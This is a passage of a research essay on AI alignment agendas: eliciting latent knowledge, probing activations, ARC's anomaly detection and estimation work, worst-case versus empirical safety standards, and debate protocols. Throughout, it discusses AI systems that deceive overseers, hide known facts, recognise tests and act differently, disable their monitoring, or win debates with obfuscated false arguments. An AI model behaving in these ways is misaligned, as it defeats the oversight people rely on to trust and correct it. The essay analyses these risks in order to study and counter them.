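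The prizes also suggest that effort produced some progress. ARC gave them to proposals that survived every counterexample it had already listed, so the breaker needed a new assumption to defeat them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, describes ARC's aim as maximising the number of pessimistic assumptions needed for a strategy to fail. By that measure, a proposal that eventually breaks can still be an improvement.

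Another prizewinning family of proposals involves training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first predictor is simple enough that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter needs only a small update to stay honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers are similarly optimistic. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, unrelated way of modelling the world. The reporter then needs a whole new translation at once, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new part. A theorist can reject the strategy for this reason, but an experimenter would want to know whether networks actually develop this way, which theory alone can't settle.

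### Reading answers from activations

Burns and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in December 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for knowledge in a model's activations without using any human labels. For each yes-or-no question, they write one statement $x^+$ that answers yes and another $x^-$ that answers no. They then train a small classifier, or probe, that reads the model's activations on each statement and outputs a probability $p$ that it is true. The probe minimises

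$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term in the loss penalises a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from meeting this condition by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later based its own ELK project on this work.

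Training a probe without human labels removes the bias towards copying human mistakes, but it does not separate the two reporters. If people would believe that the diamond is safe, a probe that tracks human belief gives 1 to "the diamond is safe" and 0 to its negation. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so a probe that tracks the truth can do no better. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the same consistency condition. When they added a random word to the end of each prompt, the probe often learned to detect the word.

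Mallen and colleagues ran a more direct test with "quirky" models, which err when "Bob" is in the prompt, so the experimenters know when a model's output differs from what it has learned. Across 12 datasets, they trained probes in contexts where the models answer truthfully and tested them in Bob's contexts. They mainly measured how well a score separates true statements from false ones. On this measure, the best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train it.

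The second number is more relevant to ELK, because a reporter for the vault would also learn from easy cases and then have to answer hard ones. Further experiments could measure how quickly recovery falls as the questions become harder, which would take compute and researcher time but no new concept. The design does not include a gap between human and machine understanding, since Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers and could state them in ordinary terms. They had also trained the models to give wrong answers on cue, and a model trained this way may represent the truth in an unusually accessible form.

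For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. One of the most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply so that the model would continue from there and reveal the secret. This result is useful for auditing models today, but it is weak evidence about the vault, because the secret was a simple fact that the auditor could recognise, whereas a predictor might detect tampering through patterns that people have no words for.

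### ARC's change of problem

After the proposals failed, ARC looked for a different formulation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example, but proposes detecting when the predictor forecasts a visible diamond for an unusual reason. Ordinarily, the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is still there. If the forecast for a new plan rests on some other mechanism, such as a rigged camera, a detector should flag it. This approach is attractive because nobody would need to translate all of the predictor's concepts into human ones.

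This requires a definition of the "reason" for a network's behaviour. ARC tried to define it using heuristic explanations, which are arguments that estimate a quantity without proving it, for example by treating two events as independent until someone points out a connection. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* observes that with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one, finding explanations would become a search problem with an easily computed objective. Progress would then be limited by effort rather than by a lack of ideas, at least if the search is feasible.

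ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gave ARC a clearer target by proposing the "matching sampling principle", which concerns estimates of a network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs, but this fails for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate its probability. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs.

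The principle holds that for any type of network there is a method that uses such structure and does at least as well as sampling. Let $M(c, x)$ be the network's output in context $c$ on random input $x$, and let $G(c)$ be the estimate of its average. In the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, and with a short explanation of the network's structure to work from, the method should achieve

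$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\right]$$

The right-hand side is the error one would expect from averaging that many random samples, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means matching 10,000 of them.

The method must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has checked. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that its average output is 1. A mechanistic method whose starting estimate is 0 would barely change that estimate until it had an explanation of why the other inputs should give 1 too. This much caution makes sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is checking.

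Before the principle, ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. Afterwards it could pose narrower problems, and it made progress on some of them. It reports a method that competes with sampling for wide networks with random weights, and partial progress on networks with one trained layer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a later ARC post on simple layered networks, describes the result for random weights as part of the "base case" of something like a proof by induction. The step to trained networks should be much harder. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, promising at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest, the existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

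### A new idea or an easier problem?

This history fits quite well with the view that a lack of ideas was limiting progress. In 2022 ARC paid for a burst of work and got many versions of the same proposals. Additional work became useful once ARC had a better formulation. In a personal overview from 2026, an ARC researcher calls the work on estimators "extremely parallelizable". For example, one academic could extend the method to transformers while another worked on Turing machines. ARC still learns something important from each new type of network.

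But the problem that became easier to divide up differs from the one in the 2021 report, because a network with random weights has learned nothing and so has no latent knowledge to elicit. Mechanistic anomaly detection is still the part of the agenda closest to the vault problem, and according to the same overview, nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The overview's author cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic. Work on it is mostly on hold. He also says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in trained networks.

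The matching sampling principle supplied a missing idea about estimation, but ELK in its original form still seems to need a new idea. The reformulation could be the right approach. Mathematicians often make progress by replacing a question with one they can answer, and an estimator that worked on trained networks would help measure the risk of rare catastrophes even if it never elicited any knowledge. But results on random networks are only weak evidence that ARC is getting closer to an honest reporter.

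David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theorist for a little over a year, is more sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he doubts that ARC's plan will work. One obstacle is what he calls capacity allocation. An explanation can't cover everything a network does, so an algorithm has to decide how to divide its limited capacity among different parts of the network's behaviour. Matolcsi thinks that explaining anything interesting requires this, and that nobody knows how to do it. Much of the recent progress came after he wrote, but it mainly concerns random networks, and his objection is about networks that have learned something worth explaining.

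Very few people have worked on this. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers at between one and ten. With so few, it is hard to tell whether progress is slow because more researchers would not help or because there have rarely been many. The 2022 contest added many people for a few weeks, which is a poor substitute for a larger group working on the problem for years.

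### What each camp would accept as progress

A theorist who works on worst-case ELK makes progress by finding a strategy that forces the breaker to assume something new, or a counterexample that defeats a whole family of strategies. A probe that works on fifty models doesn't qualify, because the breaker can always describe another model on which it fails. An experimenter counts it as progress when a method recovers more of what a model knows, especially on harder questions or on models trained to conceal it. Experimenters see a counterexample in which the predictor models the world atom by atom as a hypothesis about networks that nobody has yet seen.

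Researchers on both sides call their work ELK, but they are trying to answer different questions. The first is whether any affordable training strategy would produce an honest reporter, however the predictor works internally. The second is how reliably a method can extract known facts from existing models. Progress on the first seems limited by a lack of ideas, and progress on the second mostly by effort, so an outsider who hears that "ELK is bottlenecked on ideas" needs to know which question is meant. Which one to work on depends partly on whether one needs a worst-case guarantee.

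The two questions overlap. Christiano and colleagues expected theory to identify failures that experimenters should watch for, and the nine features on ARC's list could serve as designs for experiments. For example, researchers could train a predictor on a simulated world whose rules its human labellers only partly understand, and then train a reporter on the labels. They would know the simulation's true state, so they could see whether the reporter gave the truth or what the labellers believed as the gap between the two widened. ARC doubted that honesty learned in a simulation would carry over to the real world, so an honest reporter would not settle whether the training method works in the worst case, but theorists could study a dishonest one as an actual example of a human simulator.

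## Worst-case guarantees and empirical reliability as standards of success

As with ELK, researchers on other alignment agendas disagree about what would count as a solution. Those who agree on the facts can still disagree about what limits progress because they apply different standards.

### Two standards

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every case in a stated class. Let $F(A, c)$ be 1 if method $A$ fails in case $c$, and 0 if it succeeds. A guarantee over the class $C$ is the claim that

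$$\max_{c \in C} F(A, c) = 0$$

A case includes everything relevant to the outcome, such as what the model has learned and how people supervise it. The guarantee applies only to cases in the class $C$, so a theorist can make it easier to achieve, but less useful, by choosing a narrow class.

Empirical reliability is a measured low failure rate on the models and situations tested. Researchers draw cases from some distribution $D$ and try to show that the average failure rate is below a tolerable level $\varepsilon$:

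$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}[F(A, c)] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose a new training method reduces the share of test conversations in which a model deceives its users from 10 percent to 1 percent. By the empirical standard, researchers have removed nine-tenths of the problem. If another year of similar work would remove nine-tenths of what is left, the agenda is effort-limited. By the worst-case standard, they have made no progress, because the model still deceives users in some conversations. Another year of the same work would bring almost no progress either, and the agenda is idea-limited until someone finds a way to rule out the failures altogether. Conversely, a theorist who rules out a failure that no current model exhibits may make progress towards a guarantee without changing any measured failure rate.

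The standards also differ in how they treat a single counterexample. If a method fails in one of 10,000 cases, an experimenter reports a failure rate of 0.01 percent and asks whether that is tolerable. A theorist must either reopen the problem or narrow $C$ to exclude the failure and defend the exclusion.

### The case for a worst-case standard

The argument against relying on tests has three premises:

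1. Future AI systems may differ from the ones researchers have tested.
2. A capable system may recognise a test and behave differently during it.
3. People cannot correct some failures afterwards.

If all three premises are true, good results on tested cases are not enough to justify deploying a very capable system. Without the third, people could deploy the system, watch it and repair whatever went wrong. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates this premise with an inventor who can learn from earlier steam-powered pumps but has never heard of brakes and will die if the first engine is built incorrectly.

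Showing that tests are insufficient does not establish that a worst-case guarantee is achievable or necessary.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's ELK report, gives more positive reasons for the standard in *My research methodology*. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalise. He would prefer a training method that works however those facts turn out, so he rejects any method for which he can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He counts a story as plausible if it contradicts nothing he knows about the world, which is a much vaguer boundary for $C$ than a mathematician would normally accept. He also rejects methods that can't compete with unsafe alternatives.

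Christiano applied this standard, for example, to imitative generalization, a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand, instead of letting a network learn an incomprehensible one. He imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data directly off the simulation. A model that let people make the same predictions would need all the same low-level facts. The search would leave out facts about human-level concepts, because adding them would make the model more complicated without making it more accurate. He then realised that this scenario was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But a milder version, in which the AI's model is only lower-level than ours or alien to us, caused the same difficulty, so he went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

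Christiano thinks a worst-case standard may be easier to work with even though it is higher, partly because simple, extreme cases are easier to reason about. He can reject proposals on paper, as in ARC's builder and breaker game, so more computing power would help little with the theoretical stage of an agenda.

He thinks alignment needs more than ideas. He puts the chance of finding a strategy that survives every plausible story at 25 to 50 percent, and suggests even odds that no big theoretical insights are coming and that empirical work is all that matters. Even a good algorithm on paper would need code, debugging and data, and he expects spending on applied work eventually to exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude. An agenda that now lacks an idea could therefore be limited by effort as soon as someone finds one. He does not expect a proof of safety. He thinks researchers will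 at best have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, so his version of a guarantee also rests partly on a track record.

### Soares and Christiano on the hard part

Nate Soares also thinks we can learn little about the most dangerous systems from tests on current ones, but he doubts that ELK addresses the main problem. In a July 2022 post, he sorted research proposals by whether they address what he sees as the hard part of alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced a species that invented birth control.

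Soares wrote his objections as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of ELK, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the proposals. He first objects that an AI might gain new abilities outside training, much as people's technological knowledge grew suddenly through culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to train away bad behaviour quickly, even if the reporter exposed it. He also objects that the AI might develop concepts the reporter can't follow. A reporter that did keep up would presumably go through a sharp left turn too, and developers would also have to keep it honest.

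Christiano replied in the comments that this was too vague to help. ARC already describes specific ways an AI's abilities could extend to new situations, such as a robust causal model of the world or continued learning by trial and error after deployment, and asks whether a given alignment method would extend with them. He listed four ways an AI could gain new abilities that might cause trouble, including by searching internally for good policies and by deploying new algorithms. He thought some were real problems but none was fatal, and he asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed.

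Another commenter objected that making the problem concrete may be the hard part, so researchers who work only on concrete cases will miss it. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer to stop working on one known kind of attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought people discover a deeper pattern by studying particular examples.

Neither Christiano nor Soares would accept good test results as sufficient, so their dispute is about which cases belong in $C$. Christiano works on failures that someone can describe in detail, but Soares thinks this work leaves out the most important failure. Christiano's approach is easier to check and improve, but there is no way to show that a list of described cases is complete. Soares's position would be much stronger if someone described in detail a specific AI that defeated an otherwise successful ELK strategy because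 of a sharp left turn, which is what Christiano was asking for.

Soares and Christiano disagree less about effort than one might expect. Soares calls the problem "normally hard" and complains that very little effort goes into it. He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas that each attacked the hard part. His pessimism about adding researchers therefore seems to be partly about what newcomers choose to work on. Christiano says that a large enough ARC would already be studying what happens when patterns of thought compete inside a network, which suggests that even worst-case theory is short of people in some areas.

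### The case for an empirical standard

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates two situations that he thinks his colleagues often confuse. A misaligned AI that is already running may look for harmful actions its overseers will miss, so blocking most of its options achieves very little. But the process that trains it is not trying to harm anyone. If some dangerous models could pass every check, the risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce. If half of the possible models were aligned, developers would have a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one.

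The human simulator in the ELK report shows that training could produce a dishonest reporter, but not how often it would. This is a good objection to treating every counterexample as decisive. Experimenters can at least try to measure the frequency on the models they have, while theorists have no way to infer it from the counterexample.

A related worry is that theorists spend years guarding against cases that never arise. Christiano defends his less realistic cases by arguing that capable networks will probably do things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, and that a method that fails on simple versions of these is unlikely to work on complicated ones. This is a reason to use the simple cases as tests, but it doesn't establish which ones are worth funding for another year.

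Unlikely cases can also add up. Shlegeris mentions data poisoning by a terrorist who infiltrates the team labelling an AI's training data. He doubts this will happen, but thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of occurring (an invented figure), the chance of at least one occurring would be 63 percent.

He also explains why someone might work on pessimistic cases without believing in them. Suppose the probability $p$ of avoiding disaster follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, rising as alignment progress increases relative to the difficulty of the problem. A small amount of extra progress then raises $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50 percent and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1 or 99 percent. The same progress therefore raises $p$ about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at either extreme. An optimist should therefore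 concentrate on possible worlds that are worse than expected, and a pessimist on worlds that are better than expected, because $p$ is closer to 50 percent in those worlds. Asking researchers to defend their assumptions as forecasts would miss this reason for choosing them.

The empirical case also relies on people being able to improve their methods as models change. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicts that AI will spread unevenly across industries and countries, without an "AGI moment" when general human-level AI suddenly arrives. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people can learn a good deal about the next model from the current one, and an aligned model can help them supervise its successor. Small risks would still accumulate over many generations. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of ten successes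 in a row is about 60 percent.

Barak himself draws a less reassuring conclusion from the lack of discrete steps. He expects no buffer between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings, so developers might get plenty of feedback but have very little time to use it.

### What clean tests can show

The statistics of rare failures make the disagreement more precise. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

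$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is roughly 1 in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. If people used that system 10 million times a day, it could still fail ten times a day. That rate would be fine for minor errors but unacceptable for irreversible failures.

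Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no adverse effects does not show that a treatment never causes them, and recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness is an especially difficult problem in alignment, because graders who are fooled by a deception record the trial as having none.

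*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, also applies the rule to subgroups of patients. AI developers could similarly apply it to particular kinds of situation. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials gave a model the chance to disable its own monitoring, the bound for that behaviour is 5 percent, or fifty times the overall figure. The paper also notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because the bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

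The calculation requires independent trials, which thirty rewordings of the same prompt are not, and it requires deployment to resemble the test. Suppose that a share $s$ of real uses belongs to kinds of situation that never appeared in testing, while the rest match the test. With no information about the new situations, the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

$$(1-s)\frac{3}{n} + s$$

If $s$ is 1 percent, 3,000 clean trials leave room for about 11,000 failures in a million uses instead of 1,000. Unlimited testing of the same kind would only reduce this to 10,000. To reduce it much further, researchers need to sample the missing situations, which takes effort, or find a reason why good behaviour should carry over to them, which may take a new idea.

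A model that always recognises tests is the extreme case. To such a model, every real use is a new kind of situation, so $s$ is 1 and the bound is 100 percent however many tests it passes. Experimenters can try to make tests harder to recognise or look for signs of deception in the model's activations. But to know whether these measures work, they need evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, which is hard to collect from a model that hides its behaviour.

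### Between the two standards

A guarantee under stated assumptions can be a compromise between a guarantee for every imaginable case and a simple failure rate. Shlegeris gives the example of public-key cryptography, whose inventors assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message. A method that works under that assumption also works when the eavesdropper sees less. Christiano is similarly willing to add an assumption about the world if every known algorithm fails without it. He would be glad for an alignment method to depend on a few clearly defined quantities that experimenters could measure, such as whether it makes training 1 percent or a hundred times more expensive. Once theorists had reduced the problem to such quantities, much of the remaining work would be limited by effort.

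Statistical guarantees can also make assumptions explicit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a rule for when to stop testing. The rule of three covers tests with no failures, but developers usually find some. The 2026 method bounds the probability that the next input will reveal a failure unlike those already seen, and updates the bound as testing continues. Developers stop when the bound falls below a threshold they chose in advance, with a proven limit on the chance of stopping too early. The basic version assumes that test inputs come independently from the deployment distribution. An extension handles known differences between the test and deployment distributions, but developers would still need to know what deployment will look like.

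A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proof, measurement and explicit assumptions. Suppose a company wants to stop a model from sending confidential data outside its network. Its engineers might prove that all outgoing traffic passes through a filter. They might then run 3,000 attacks written by testers and find that the filter stops them all, which bounds the failure rate on attacks of that kind at about 0.1 percent. They would still have to assume that the model can't devise better attacks than the testers did.

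Another 3,000 attacks would halve the measured bound but would not make the last assumption more believable. The company might do better to hire more skilled testers, or to find a way to elicit the model's best attacks. A safety case can help identify what limits progress, because it separates the claims that more effort would strengthen from those that need something new. The main danger is that a precise figure for one claim distracts people from a doubtful assumption elsewhere.

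The right standard also depends on the stakes. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A change in the inputs may make the system behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

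Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most some constant times

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

If $\rho$ is \$1, $k$ is 100, $T$ is a million and the constant is 1, the bound comes to \$100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 1 cent per decision. Standard proofs of such bounds require convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, but Christiano expects networks to behave similarly. When a single decision could cause a catastrophe, $\rho$ is enormous and the bound is useless. He therefore divides alignment roughly into a low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate the second.

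Even when stakes are low, an agenda can be limited by missing ideas rather than by effort. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change would have to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the pieces. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that show up in the training signal, so even when average performance is the right standard, researchers may lack an idea for how to find out what the model knows.

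## Whether AI debate needs better theory or more human experiments

Like ELK, debate is meant to get honest answers from a model that knows more than its supervisors. Developers train two copies of a model to argue and reward the one that persuades a judge. Theorists study idealised debates, while experimenters observe real debates between people or language models. Researchers disagree about which kind of work debate needs more.

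### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

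After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without running the debate.

In one example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. But if both agents make their best reply at every turn, the result is evidence about the arguments they left out, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

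They also had a theoretical reason for optimism. Suppose the judge is an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice wants $H$ to say yes to question $q$ and Bob wants it to say no, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until the judge agrees with her. With polynomially many turns, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A judge working alone could settle only problems in P, which appears to be a much easier class.

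For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below $2^{20}$ (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after 20 splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number.

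The theorem assumes that the judge applies $H$ without error and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The second assumption matters a lot in the example because Bob has to know which half contains the wrong count. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The researchers' one formal experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4 percent of digits. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time, but only 74.4 percent when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. The researchers also played an informal version with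 human debaters, who argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely hard to lie. They expected much of the remaining work to be empirical.

### What human debaters discovered

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people about physics problems. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then began to accept only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would still find the debate questions hard.

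Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules in response. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules required them to state explicit claims and objections. Others made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved at the moment of the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so one workaround was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

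Researchers could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can efficiently locate. A dishonest debater could often build one.

They illustrate the method with formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater picks a claim $A$ that seems equally likely to be true or false, then asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is false, the first assertion is false, and if $A$ is true, the second is false because $F$ is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which assertion to attack. The debater can defend each assertion the same way with another uncertain claim, which doubles the number of assertions but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each with about a 0.1 percent chance of being the false one.

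The physics arguments were less tidy, but Barnes and Christiano thought people could probably construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they were studying. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each before they were half written, and a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in individual claims to side with the honest debater.

### One error among a thousand steps

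Suppose, for example, that Alice falsely says 8,633 is prime. A composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 92.9, so she splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true, but the one about 81 to 90 is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

Bob can know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her error is. If $N$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{8632}$ by 8,633 leaves 7,020, so 8,633 is composite, but Bob can't tell from this calculation which interval contains a factor.

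With a number this small, Bob could test all the candidates. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that it is composite, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor it, so Bob can say only that at least one interval claim is false. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because Bob might convince the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. They worry more about the physics arguments, which show no such obvious sign of trouble.

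Now suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is false, and the judge can check only one. If Bob has no idea where the error is, the chance of finding it is

$$\frac{1}{1000} = 0.1\%$$

A step that passes the check tells the judge almost nothing. If the judge began by thinking the argument equally likely to be flawless or to contain one error, the probability that it is flawless rises to

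$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 50.03\%$$

Checking one random step each time the debate is repeated would require about 3,000 debates for a 95 percent chance of finding the error. But if Alice needed 100 false steps to reach her conclusion, 30 random checks would find one about 96 percent of the time.

This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only arguments small enough to search or arguments whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. Before these experiments, they had hoped debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write down. They now thought that if debaters had realistic computing power, judges could trust only conclusions the debaters had the resources to verify in full.

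Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The new observation in 2020 was that people could often create the problem in ordinary language, in a way that judges could hardly distinguish from honest argument.

### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her full argument. In the simplest version, the argument has $T$ steps, each of which a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

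Bob can find the error because he can read the whole argument and predict how a person would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with roughly $T \log T$ steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge.

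The theorem also extends to human answers that are partly random, since people's judgements vary. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes, and the judge asks people only about the step that Bob disputes. This version requires the argument to be insensitive to small changes in human judgement. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final conclusion may shift by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$.

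An argument that needs 1,000 judgements all to be right has a $K$ of nearly 1,000. $K^2$ is then about a million, so the protocol is worse than having people check all 1,000 steps. It saves effort only when $K$ is well below the square root of $T$, which is about 32 here. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, regardless of $T$. Theorists often choose constants to simplify a proof, so a practical version might need far fewer.

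A more basic limitation is that someone has to be able to write out the argument. For RSA-2048, Alice would have to list every possible factor she had ruled out, which is impossible. A model might also have learned a shortcut of 1,000 steps that each take another 1,000 to explain to a person, making the full argument a million steps long. The theorem also assumes that the models can predict human judgement very accurately, and leaves open what happens when people are systematically wrong about some questions.

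### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice go back to splitting a claim into parts without writing everything out. But Bob no longer has to find her error. He only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. Alice, the prover, states whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
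2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice wins or loses her bet according to the difference between Bob's earlier probability and the one that his new probabilities imply.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
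6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, which settles Alice's final bet.

Suppose that Alice splits the search for a factor into 1,000 intervals, and that exactly one contains a factor. Bob can say that one of her claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his earlier view that the number is composite, so Alice can't catch him in an inconsistency. He gives each interval claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true. If Alice knows no more than he does, picks an interval at random and bets that his probability is too low, her expected gain is

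$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

Alice can benefit only if she knows something about the factor's location that Bob doesn't. In practice she would reach 1,000 intervals over several rounds, because the proven limit on how much computation Bob needs contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

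The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of times Alice can split a claim and $\eta$ a small error that Bob can reduce with more computation. The first part, soundness, protects against a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is an estimator that needs comparable computing effort and limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

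The second part, completeness, ensures that an honest Alice can win. If she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, no matter how powerful Bob is. Together, the two parts reward Alice for answering correctly.

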